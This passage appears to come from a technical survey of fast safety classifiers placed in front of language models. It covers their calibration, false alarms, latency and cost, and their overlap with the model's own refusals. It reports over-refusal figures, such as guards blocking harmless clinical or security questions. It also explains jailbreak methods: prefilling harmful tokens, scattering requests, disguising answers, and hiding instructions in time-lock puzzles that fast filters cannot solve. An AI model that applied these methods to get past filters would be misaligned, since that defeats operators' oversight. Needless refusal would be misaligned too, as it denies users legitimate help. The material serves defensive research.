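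A classifier's scores become miscalibrated when the share of harmful prompts changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a content filter trained when 20% of posts were unsafe and still used after the share rose to 35%. If nothing else has changed, the correction multiplies each score's odds by the ratio of the new overall odds of harm to the old, (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80), or about 2.15. A score of 0.5 should therefore become 0.68.

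For a classifier like Reflex-Guard, the correction goes the other way and is far larger. Half of its training prompts are harmful. If its scores are calibrated for that mix, a prompt that scores 0.8 in traffic with 0.1% harmful prompts has only a 0.4% chance of being harmful. An operator who considers a missed attack three times as bad as a wrong block would need a threshold of about 0.997 instead of 0.25.

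No such formula exists when the prompts themselves change, because the classifier may give new attacks the same scores as harmless text. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision is correct. On datasets left out of training, even the best had an average calibration error of 0.206. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a finding that 50 labelled examples from the new distribution can restore most of the lost calibration. But if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 50 will usually contain no attacks.

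A low calibration error can also hide missed attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on documents, some of which contained hidden harmful instructions. The detector's calibration error was only 0.062, even though it gave the attacks an average score of about 0.09. Attacks made up 7% of the test, so the errors on them had little effect on the total. A detector that gave every document a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated on this test, but it couldn't distinguish attacks from other documents.

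Biswas also reports that three detectors assigned an average harm score of 0.01 or less to the attacks they missed. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack was missed only if it scored below the threshold.

### Which harmless prompts get blocked

Detectors raise more false alarms on harmless prompts that share words or topics with attacks. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested the detectors on 339 harmless prompts containing words common in injections. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 13% and 19% of them, and ProtectAI's detector flagged 46%.

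Guard models have similar trouble with harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Exstill* (2026) compares several guards on PHTest, a set of these prompts. The paper's own guard flagged 9.8% of them, while three others flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. One of the three flagged more than twice as many as the paper's guard, but their F1 scores for detecting harm were within about a point of each other, so an operator comparing guards by F1 would have missed the difference.

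*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) tested four guards on 1,000 harmless clinical questions and 1,100 dangerous ones. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 98.6% of the dangerous questions but blocked 7.4% of the harmless ones, including one about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous ones.

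Computer security has the same problem, since defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. The best figures are for refusals by the target models themselves, not by a separate classifier. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), three models refused 30.5% of legitimate defensive requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. A classifier trained on attack prompts could easily learn to associate the same words with attacks.

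Harmless prompts in languages other than English may also be at risk of being wrongly blocked. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard can do well on English tests and much worse in other languages if it never learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts in them. One possible cause of false alarms is that a non-Latin script alone raises the harm score. Reflex-Guard's tests couldn't reveal this, because all their Bengali prompts are harmful.

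None of these studies gives a separate false positive rate for fiction. Requests for stories about crime are probably among those wrongly blocked, since many jailbreaks use fictional scenarios. People also disagree about which requests for humour are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists "Tell me a joke about men" as a prompt that an English benchmark labels harmful but HaloGuard's own rules treat as safe. A guard's false positive rate therefore depends partly on who labelled the test prompts.

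Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuned guard models, not from shallow classifiers on embeddings. Shallow classifiers may well do worse, because general-purpose encoders place texts on the same topic close together whatever their purpose. Ahmed and colleagues write that their harmless prompts include medical and legal questions, but they don't give a false positive rate for those questions alone.

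### Alternatives to blocking

An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding to flagged prompts with something milder than blocking. The simplest option is to log them and answer anyway. This gives no immediate protection, but it lets the operator measure the flag rate on real traffic before turning the filter on, as Anthropic did in its trial. Having people review every flagged prompt is rarely practical. Reflex-Guard would flag roughly 54,900 of every million prompts, and reviewing those at one minute each would take about 915 hours.

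Instead of blocking a request, the system could warn the user or ask what the request is for. This delays an honest user by a few seconds, but an attacker can ignore the warning or lie about the purpose. Asking also gives the attacker another attempt, so this option suits mild risks better than severe ones.

Blocking can be a poor response even when the classifier is right about the topic. Li and colleagues scored answers to dangerous medical questions by whether they offered safe, useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2 out of 100 on its own and 1.3 with Llama Guard 3 1B in front of it, because blocked users got no guidance. The operator could instead pass such prompts to the target model with an added instruction to answer cautiously.

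The last option is to send doubtful prompts to a stronger check. Ahmed and colleagues recommend human review or a slower language model for prompts near the threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. The system blocks prompts with high scores and lets the target model answer those with middling scores, but checks the answers. With a single threshold of 0.50, the same filter blocked 24 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous.

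Two thresholds are useful only if some scores fall between them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before deciding were almost exactly 0 or 1. Logistic regression usually gives a smoother range of scores, but that doesn't help with an attack that scores as low as ordinary text.

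## What a separate classifier adds to an aligned model

A front-line classifier prevents harm only when it blocks a prompt that the target model would not have refused. Its benefit therefore depends on why alignment training fails and whether the classifier fails on the same prompts.

### Why alignment training leaves gaps

Qi and colleagues traced many failures of alignment training to the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to the aligned version of Llama 2 7B, 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version with only pretraining begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. The same opening lowered the rate for the pretrained Gemma 7B from 85% to 1%. Both models could evidently continue a refusal after pretraining alone, so alignment training could make them look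 safe by changing little more than the opening words.

To check whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared the aligned and pretrained models on a set of harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions,

D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v)),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and the pretrained model give to token v as the next token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is 0 if the predictions are identical. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so alignment training had made harmful answers unlikely to start but had done little to stop them once they were under way.

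When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama answered harmfully 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Trying many sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token, produced harmful answers to 55% of the instructions.

Both attacks leave the prompt unchanged, so a classifier trained on plain harmful requests should catch it as often as it would without the attack. The attacks also require an interface that lets the user start the answer or change the sampling settings, which some services don't offer. A third attack, which succeeded on 37% of the instructions, adds machine-generated text to the prompt, so the classifier has to recognize the harmful request despite the added text.

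Qi and colleagues tried to repair the weakness with 256 training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. After this training, a five-token harmful opening worked only 3% of the time, but the attack with machine-generated text still worked 18% of the time. Another layer would therefore still have many attacks to catch.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* explains why ordinary training concentrates on the opening of a refusal. Training adjusts the raw score behind each token's probability p in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.95, because the rest of the refusal follows naturally, the later word gets one nineteenth of the adjustment (0.05 versus 0.95). The paper's proof assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1. In its measurements, the average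 was only around 0.5, so later tokens still get a substantial adjustment and the proof describes only a tendency.

The explanation also predicts that a harmful passage can redirect an answer at any point, even after the model has started to refuse. In tests on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, harmful text placed inside a refusal led to a harmful answer more than 75% of the time. The researchers then gave Llama further training of three kinds and tested it with harmful passages of 50 tokens:

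| Further training | Passage at the start of the answer | Passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening (as in Qi and colleagues) | 9% | 22% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 positions | 11% | 3% |

For the third kind, the researchers searched each refusal for the position where the model was most likely to continue harmfully, and trained the model to refuse from there. This also reduced the success rate of an attack with machine-generated text from 34.5% to 2.5%.

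In *Any-Depth Alignment*, several models that had refused nearly every plain harmful request refused fewer than 10% when the answer already began with 25 harmful tokens. A version of Gemma 2 9B with the repair from Qi and colleagues refused only 47% to 61% after 500 such tokens. The paper proposes a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. It interrupts the answer at intervals and inserts the marker that opens the model's turn. The model then often refuses, as it would at the start of an answer. A faster version applies a linear probe to the hidden state at the marker, without generating extra text. The probe stopped nearly all harmful answers at every depth tested, up to 2,500 tokens, and cut the average success rate of several prompt-based attacks from over 50% to under 3%.

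If developers adopt such repairs, fewer attacks will succeed against the model, so a classifier will add less. The remaining attacks may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

### When both checks fail

Suppose that the model gives harmful answers to a share m of attacks, and that the classifier misses a share c of the same attacks. The share that gets past both is

mc + r√(m(1 − m)c(1 − c)),

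where r is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The first term is the share that would get through if the failures were unrelated. The second is their covariance, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. With m = 0.10 and c = 0.20, the first term is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12, which gives these results:

| Correlation r | Attacks that get past both | Share missed among attacks that beat the model |
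|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 80% |
| 0.67 | 10.0% | 100% |

The share of attacks that get past both the classifier and the model never exceeds 10%, because only 10% get past the model. The correlation between their failures is negative if the classifier does better on attacks that get past the model than on others. At a correlation of about −0.17, no attack would get past both.

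A classifier's overall miss rate can therefore be misleading. Imagine 1,000 attacks, 100 of which get past the model. Classifier A misses 10% of all attacks but 80% of those 100, while classifier B misses 40% of all attacks but only 30% of those 100. A looks far better on a benchmark, yet 80 attacks get past both A and the model, compared with 30 with B.

The same correlation reduces the classifier's benefit more when the model is better aligned. If only 1% of attacks beat the model and the classifier still misses 20% of all attacks, a correlation of 0.1 means that the classifier misses 60% of the attacks that beat the model, compared with 32% when 10% of attacks beat it. Repeated attempts increase the risk further. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past both layers, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 18% of the time. With a 5.6% chance per attempt, that rises to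 44%.

For harmless requests, however, correlation helps, because the model and the classifier wrongly refuse more of the same requests. In the earlier example, where the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and the classifier 5%, the two together refuse 6.9% if their errors are unrelated and about 6.0% if the correlation is 0.3. A classifier that catches different harmful requests from the model may also block different harmless ones, so better protection may come with more wrongful refusals.

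### Whether the failures coincide

The best evidence that different kinds of checks make different mistakes comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. They compared three classifiers on about 7,000 conversations in which testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two were separate language models fine-tuned as guards, and the third was a linear probe on the activations of the target model, Claude Sonnet 4. They ranked the conversations by each classifier's score and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger guard's than the two guards' rankings agreed with each other, even though all three classifiers were trained on the same kind of data.

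Averaging the probe's score with the better guard's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two guards' scores. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for the averages, but equal weights did almost as well, so that choice probably made little difference.

This result suggests that a separate model and the target model's internals provide partly different information, which is encouraging for a classifier with its own encoder. But it compares classifiers with each other, not with the target model's refusals. That difference matters because a probe can detect harm in the activations of a model that answers anyway. The classifiers also had access to the model's answers, which a front-line classifier does not have.

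A more direct test runs the same attacks on an aligned model with and without a filter. Goren and colleagues did this for AlignTree, their filter based on the target model's activations. The percentages of attacks that succeeded were as follows:

| Target model | Malware requests | Instruction overrides | Jailbreaks reworded by a language model | Jailbreaks evolved by a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
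| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 91 → 4 | 50 → 41 | 51 → 6 | 48 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 → 5 | 43 → 18 | 14 → 9 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 → 10 | 50 → 40 | 36 → 10 | 6 → 1 |

With the four tests weighted equally, the filter stopped 79% of the attacks that beat the small Qwen model, but only 52% of those that beat Llama and 47% of those that beat Gemma. We would expect this if attacks that beat a better-aligned model are also harder for a filter to catch. The gap could also arise because AlignTree needs a separate classifier for each model, and some may be better than others. Goren and colleagues also write that AlignTree's effectiveness depends heavily on how well aligned the model already is.

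The individual figures are rough. Each test seems to have used about 100 prompts, so Llama's drop from 9% to 5% may be only four prompts. Adding the filter apparently reduced Llama's refusals of harmless questions in one test from 2% to 1%. A filter that only blocks prompts can't reduce refusals, so the results must vary between runs. The filter was also trained on other examples of the two kinds of jailbreaks. It wasn't trained on malware requests or instruction overrides, and it stopped most of the malware requests that got past Qwen and Gemma but only about a fifth of the instruction overrides.

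Qian and colleagues report much larger gains for the Hidden State Filter. It cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 79% to 2% on the weakly aligned Mistral 7B, and from 24% to 0.3% on the strongly aligned Llama 2 7B. By these figures, the filter stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on either model, with no sign that those that succeeded on the strongly aligned model were harder to filter.

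But these results depend on how many closing tokens the filter uses. The main results for Llama use seven, while those for Mistral match the results for three. With seven tokens on Mistral, one kind of jailbreak would have succeeded 62% of the time instead of 8%. The researchers seem to have picked the best of eight settings for each model using the same attacks they report, so the 98% is probably too high for new attacks. With six or eight tokens on Llama, two kinds of jailbreak succeeded more often than without a filter. A blocking filter can't cause this either, so the two sets of tests must have differed in some other way.

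Slater tested a combined system on three small aligned models, using 520 plain harmful requests for each. The system starts with no rules for screening prompts. GPT-4o reviews every answer, and whenever it finds a harmful one, the system writes new rules. By Slater's count, the models failed to refuse 699 of the 1,560 requests, and the system stopped all but four of the resulting harmful answers. But the 699 may include requests that the models would have refused, because a request that the rules block never reaches the model.

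GPT-4o also stopped most of the attacks itself, and Slater acknowledges that the attack success rate would stay low without the rules. In one test, the rules alone blocked 178 of 260 new requests (68%), but the target was a version of Mistral without alignment training. When the system could write only embedding rules, which block prompts similar to a known attack, they blocked 36 of 520 requests.

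In another of Slater's tests, the system received the 41 requests that Llama Guard 4 had missed. The prompt rules blocked only 5 of them (12%), compared with an average of 278 out of 520 (53%) when the system received every request. This drop is consistent with the two filters tending to miss the same requests, but much of it may be because the rules had only 41 requests to learn from instead of 520.

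Guard models do much better when they can see part of the answer. When its answer already began with 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in each of four collections. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that Llama Guard 4, given both the request and the opening, flagged 91% to 95% of these requests. A separate model can therefore catch nearly all the harmful requests that an aligned model fails to refuse, at least when the harmful text has already been written. However, the same guard wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless cases in a test of general knowledge.

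The systems in these tests use the target model's activations, hand the final decision to a large language model, or judge text the target model has already written, so the tests don't show what a shallow classifier on a frozen encoder adds to an aligned model. Ayub and Majumdar, Galinkin and Sablotny, and Ahmed and colleagues report detection rates for such classifiers, but those rates don't show what the classifiers add to an aligned model either.

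An operator could fairly easily measure how often the classifier misses attacks that succeed against the model. The operator would send a varied set of attacks to the model without the classifier, keep the ones that produce harmful answers, and then run the classifier on those prompts at its normal threshold. With 200 successful attacks and a miss rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The operator would need to repeat the test after changing the model, because a new model fails on different attacks.

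An operator could also train the classifier on such attacks, holding some out for testing. Training would then focus on the model's weaknesses rather than on requests it already refuses, which should make the failures of the classifier and the model less correlated. This might lower the classifier's score on an ordinary benchmark while making the combined system safer.

### Harm that the prompt doesn't show

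Even a perfect check of the prompt can't detect harm that appears only in the answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The request for the plan could be entirely innocent.

A model that samples its tokens at random may also refuse a prompt once and answer it harmfully the next time. A prompt classifier gives the same prompt the same score every time, so the operator has to either always block the prompt or accept some harmful answers.

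Other harmful requests become recognisable only when the model responds to them. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers got past a prompt classifier by scattering a request through otherwise harmless text. These attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it put the pieces back together. Attackers also asked for answers in disguised language, which a classifier given only the answer could misclassify. Anthropic therefore switched to a classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt, which roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses.

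A filter can reduce harm even when it fails to block an attack, because an attacker who has to disguise a request may get a worse answer. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions when asked normally, but 32% and 49% under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. The drop varies so much between disguises that the researchers expect attackers to find ones that weaken the answers less.

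*Any-Depth Alignment* provides some evidence that the end of the prompt is an early point to judge a conversation. It plots hidden states from harmful and harmless conversations at different points in the answer. The two groups overlapped immediately after the prompt, but the states at the inserted marker separated clearly as the answer got longer. The plots have only two dimensions, so the groups may have been easier to separate in the full hidden states. Still, the plots suggest that part of the evidence doesn't exist until the model has started writing.

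Harm can also build up over a conversation. A later message may be as short as "and the next step?", which has no harmful content without the answer before it. Scoring all the user's messages together, as Qiu and Li did, doesn't help when the harmful content is in the model's earlier answers, unless the operator also includes those in the classifier's input.

### Training the model with its filter in mind

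Developers usually train the model and its output filter separately, but what the model writes affects how well the filter works. Ball and Haupt (2026) point out in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a model to avoid being filtered can teach it to write answers that fall just below the filter's threshold. The filter makes most of its mistakes near that threshold, so more harmful answers get through and more harmless ones get blocked.

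Their alternative, called Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for answers that are easy to classify. Suppose that a correct decision by the filter is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 1. If an answer has a 50% chance of being harmful, blocking it and showing it both have an expected value of 0. If the chance is 10%, showing the answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and if it is 90%, blocking it is worth 0.8. Ball and Haupt prove that, under fairly general conditions, the system does worst exactly at the best threshold. They train the model with the reward

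R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model and t is the probability of harm according to the filter, Llama Guard 2.

In tests of the method on three Qwen models and one Gemma model, GPT-4.1 graded what users would receive after filtering. The average harm score fell for all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Helpfulness rose clearly for two models and didn't change significantly for the other two.

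The reward is just as high for a clearly harmful answer as for a clearly harmless one, because the filter is supposed to block the harmful one. In a variant, Ball and Haupt rewarded the model for more obviously harmful answers to prompts that a classifier considered harmful, and for safer answers to other prompts. Harm rose for three of the four models, from 0.14 to 0.27 for the largest, and helpfulness fell for all four. The models refused less and wrote more explicit answers, and the filter didn't block all of them. This is a good reason not to weaken a model's own refusals just because there is a filter.

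Filter size also mattered, with smaller filters letting through both more harm and more helpful answers. Before any extra training, Qwen 2.5 7B had a harm score of 0.19 when filtered by the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2, 0.46 with a 2-billion-parameter guard and 0.50 with a 125-million-parameter guard. Its helpfulness score was about 3.0 with the two smaller guards and 2.7 with Llama Guard 2. Training the model with either smaller guard reduced harm but also lowered helpfulness, by 0.89 points with the 2-billion-parameter guard and 0.31 with the 125-million-parameter guard.

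Boundary Guidance doesn't transfer directly to a front-line classifier, because training changes what the model writes and can't move users' prompts away from the threshold. A developer could instead give the model extra refusal training on harmful prompts that the classifier misses or scores close to the threshold, though Ball and Haupt didn't test this. The method also relies on the filter being right when it is confident. Ball and Haupt warn that the model might otherwise learn to produce more answers that the filter confidently misjudges, which is a serious concern for shallow classifiers that give unfamiliar attacks very low scores.

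### Limits on filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue that there will always be some attacks that a filter with much less computing power than the model cannot detect. Their main theorem shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there can be a language model and a source of attack prompts that make it give harmful answers, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attacks from the harmless prompts.

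The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a fixed number of steps to solve. The standard version repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. With n = 77, starting from 2, ten squarings give the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this work by reducing the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves 4, and 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use much larger primes and many more squarings. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help.

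In the proof, an attacker uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model can run long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter can't. The proof requires the filter to be much faster than the model, and a front-line classifier clearly is, since speed is the main reason to use one.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's conclusion that filters outside the model can't achieve safety. The researchers built the model in the proof specifically to find and solve the puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no fast filter can be reliable for every possible model. It doesn't establish how many real attacks a filter will miss on a particular model, or that a filter adds nothing to alignment training. It also requires varied harmless prompts, so it doesn't apply to a service that accepts only a few fixed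 questions.

The weakness exists in practice as well as in theory. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that attackers could exploit the gap between filter and model in four chat services already in use.

Further theorems show that the attacks can escape any filter that is practical to run, including slow ones, if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key the attacker can use. This would matter mainly if the model were working with the attacker. Another theorem describes harmful answers that no efficient output filter can recognise, even one that runs for longer than the model. Filters that reword prompts instead of blocking them face a similar limit if text can carry hidden watermarks that survive the rewording.

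The main theorem depends on the unproved assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. Puzzles based on repeated squaring fail if someone can find the secret primes efficiently, which a large enough quantum computer could do. Ball and colleagues cite newer puzzles based on learning with errors, the problem of solving equations with small random errors added, which researchers hope will resist quantum computers. They consider extending their proof to other kinds of puzzles, so breaking repeated squaring wouldn't necessarily invalidate the argument. The theorems about shared and published keys need one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and public-key encryption respectively, and nobody has proved that either exists.

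If all these assumptions were false, the proofs would no longer apply, but small classifiers wouldn't get any better at detecting attacks. A classifier with 33 million parameters would still have to classify prompts written for a model hundreds of times its size.

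## Latency, cost and updating

An operator might accept these limits in return for a check that is fast, cheap and easy to change. The size of those advantages depends on the hardware, the traffic volume and the classifier's design.

### Where the time goes

Ahmed and colleagues timed each part of Reflex-Guard on a small GPU, an NVIDIA Tesla T4, processing one prompt at a time. Cleaning up the text took less than 0.1 milliseconds (ms) and the encoder took 35.3 ms. LightGBM, the fastest of the seven classifiers, added 2.3 ms and logistic regression added 2.7 ms. The random forest added 132 ms, almost four times as long as the encoder took. Random forests were the most accurate classifiers in the 2024 studies by Ayub and Majumdar and by Galinkin and Sablotny, so an operator may have to choose between accuracy and speed. A more efficient implementation might reduce the difference in speed.

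Ahmed and colleagues also timed 100 whole requests, which include overhead such as converting data and waiting for the GPU. The delays in milliseconds were as follows:

| Classifier | Sum of the parts | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 37.6 | 41.7 | 54.9 | 285 |
| Logistic regression | 38.0 | 40.9 | 53.2 | 326 |
| HistGradientBoosting | 44.7 | 53.3 | 69.8 | 464 |
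| Random forest | 166.9 | 181.5 | 194.0 | 423 |

The means are higher than the medians because a few requests took much longer than the rest. Ahmed and colleagues consider 100 ms the limit for real-time use, and even with LightGBM the slowest request took at least 285 ms. But with only 100 prompts, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two slowest requests, so it is a rough estimate at best.

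The paper's main claim of 95.9% recall at 37.6 ms combines HistGradientBoosting's recall with LightGBM's speed. This hardly matters for recall, since LightGBM reached 95.8%. More seriously, Ahmed and colleagues call 37.6 ms the end-to-end delay, but it is only the sum of the component times. LightGBM's mean for whole requests was 54.9 ms. Another comparison in the same paper reverses the order of the two classifiers, with means of 65.2 ms for LightGBM and 52.9 ms for HistGradientBoosting, so these measurements are too noisy to rank the faster classifiers.

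The comparison with larger guards is weaker still. Ahmed and colleagues report a 255 ms delay for Llama Guard 2, but they took that figure from earlier work rather than running the model on their own GPU. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Llama Guard 3 1B took 41 ms on an NVIDIA A100, a much faster GPU, and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard took 418 ms. A one-billion-parameter guard on a fast GPU can therefore be about as quick as Reflex-Guard on a slow one.

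Ahmed and colleagues also rank the systems by an efficiency score,

recall × 100 ÷ log₂(delay + 1),

with the delay in milliseconds. Logistic regression gets 16.8 and Llama Guard 2 gets 11.9. The score ignores false alarms, so a filter that blocked every prompt within 1 ms would get 100.

Some classifiers don't need a GPU. Neves and colleagues report an average of about 50 ms for GuardNet on an ordinary desktop CPU. They run it inside the web application, which saves the time of sending each prompt to a separate service. The application loads the networks when the first request arrives, so the first user after a restart waits longer. But a small model isn't always fast without a GPU. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Mamba-130M took 24 ms on an A100 GPU and 1,696 ms on a CPU.

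Guards that reason about each prompt are far slower. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two agents (language models that can use tools). One compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks and summaries of known attack methods, and the other checks the answer. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini running both agents, the prompt check took 6.8 seconds on average and the answer check 3.6 seconds. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this time to calls to OpenAI's service, but that includes the time GPT-4.1-mini takes to write about 1,600 tokens for each prompt check, so a faster connection would help only a little.

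In their tests, the slower check caught 93% of jailbreaks aimed at one small model, compared with 68% for Llama Guard 4, but it also flagged more harmless prompts (1.6% against 0.1%).

### Busy servers, long prompts and parallel checks

All these figures are for one request at a time. On a busy server, prompts also have to wait for each other. If each check takes s milliseconds, the server is busy for a share ρ of the time, and prompts arrive at random, the average wait before a check starts is

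W = ρs ÷ (2(1 − ρ)).

At 37.6 ms per check, one copy of Reflex-Guard can handle at most 26 prompts a second. When 20 arrive each second, the copy is busy 75% of the time, and a prompt waits an average of 57 ms before its check starts, which is longer than the check itself. When 25 arrive each second, the average wait is about 295 ms. Ahmed and colleagues suggest spreading prompts across several copies running in parallel.

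Another solution is to have the encoder process prompts in batches. An encoder with 33 million parameters needs at most about 7 billion arithmetic operations for a 100-token prompt, and a Tesla T4 can perform about 8 trillion a second. The arithmetic should therefore take about 1 ms, so most of the 35 ms is probably overhead, much of which occurs only once per batch. If a batch of 16 prompts took 50 ms, for example, one copy could handle 320 prompts a second instead of 26. However, the first prompt in each batch has to wait for the others to arrive.

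The delay also matters less if the operator runs the classifier and the target model at the same time and holds back the answer until the check is finished. If the target model takes 400 ms to produce its first token, a check of 55 ms or 255 ms adds no delay, while a check of 6.8 seconds adds 6.4 seconds. A shallow classifier therefore has little speed advantage over a medium-sized guard in this arrangement, though it may still be cheaper.

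Running the classifier and the target model at the same time wastes the target model's compute on prompts the classifier blocks. If the target model is an agent that can send emails or make purchases, it also must not take such actions until the check is finished.

Long prompts take longer to check. Most encoders compare every token with every other token, so part of the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 8,192 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 512 but has 256 times as many pairs of tokens. Splitting the longer prompt into 16 equal chunks reduces the number of pairs to a sixteenth, and the encoder can process the chunks as a batch. Ahmed and colleagues don't give the lengths of the prompts they timed, so their averages may not apply to a service where users paste in long documents.

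Conversations also increase the amount of computation. If the operator rescores all the user's messages whenever a new one arrives, the encoder processes 5,500 tokens over ten 100-token messages, compared with 1,000 if it processes each message only once.

### Price per million requests

The researchers behind *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* converted delays into prices, using Amazon's list prices for rented machines in December 2025:

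| Classifier | Delay | Machine's hourly price | Price per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word counts | 3.4 ms | $0.202 | $0.17 |
| LightGBM on word counts | 49.4 ms | $0.202 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 24.3 ms | $1.006 | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 27.5 ms | $1.006 | $7.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 48.5 ms | $1.006 | $13.54 |

An hour has 3.6 million milliseconds, so the price of a million requests is

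hourly price × delay in milliseconds ÷ 3.6.

The paper's formula divides by 3,600, which would make every price 1,000 times too low. Dividing by 3.6 reproduces every published price except the support vector machine's, which comes out at $0.19 instead of $0.17. The $0.17 figure would fit an hourly computer price of about $0.179, a quarter of what the paper's appendix implies for a computer four times as large. The researchers may therefore have used two different prices for the same computer.

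LightGBM took 49 ms, while a support vector machine with the same kind of input took only 5.3 ms, so LightGBM's trees probably account for about 44 ms of its time.

The prices are estimates, because the researchers didn't run anything on Amazon's machines. They timed the two word-count classifiers on a 32-core server but priced them for a machine with four virtual cores. They timed the other three models on an A100 but priced them for a machine with a cheaper GPU. Delays on the cheaper machines would probably be longer, which would raise the prices.

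The rule also assumes that the machine is never idle. A service that gets a million requests a month and keeps its machine running all the time would pay about $734 a month for the GPU machine, whichever of the three models it runs, or about $147 for the machine without a GPU. For a small service, the cost depends mainly on whether the classifier needs a GPU. A very busy service could pay less than the prices in the table by batching prompts.

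None of the five classifiers uses embeddings from a frozen encoder. By the same rule, Reflex-Guard, with a mean latency of 55 ms, would cost about $7.60 per million requests on a small GPU rented for $0.50 an hour (an illustrative price). The fine-tuned DeBERTa costs about the same, so an embedding classifier isn't necessarily cheaper to run than a small fine-tuned guard. GuardNet, at 50 ms, would cost about $2.80 per million requests on the machine without a GPU, if that machine were as fast as the team's desktop processor.

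Checking a prompt with the agents described by Chang and colleagues costs about $0.006 if the first agent blocks it and $0.009 if both agents run, or $6,000 to $9,000 per million prompts. Even the lower figure is more than 440 times the price of the fine-tuned Gemma, so few operators could afford to use such a guard on every prompt.

### Retraining for new attacks

Updating a shallow classifier takes very little computation. At 35.3 ms per prompt, Reflex-Guard's encoder could process all 26,000 training prompts in about 15 minutes, even without batching. If the operator stores the resulting vectors, adding 500 examples of a new attack takes about 18 seconds of encoding, followed by retraining the classifier on the old and new vectors together.

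Fine-tuning an entire encoder takes longer than training only a classifier on its embeddings, but usually not long enough to matter. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) reports training times of about one to four hours on a single GPU for guards with 234 to 635 million parameters. Finding examples of a new attack, labelling them and testing the new version may well take longer than the training.

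*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well defences can adapt after seeing only a few examples. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, so the researchers looked for ways to fix weaknesses quickly instead of trying to prevent all of them. They used six attack strategies, including conversations that escalate gradually, requests written in code, and very long prompts full of examples of a model misbehaving.

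For each strategy, the defences received a few examples of successful attacks, in some runs only one. The language model Llama 3.1 70B then made 1,000 attempts to write variants that kept the form of the original attack but asked for something else harmful. The researchers call this step proliferation. Some variants lost the harmful request or the structure of the attack.

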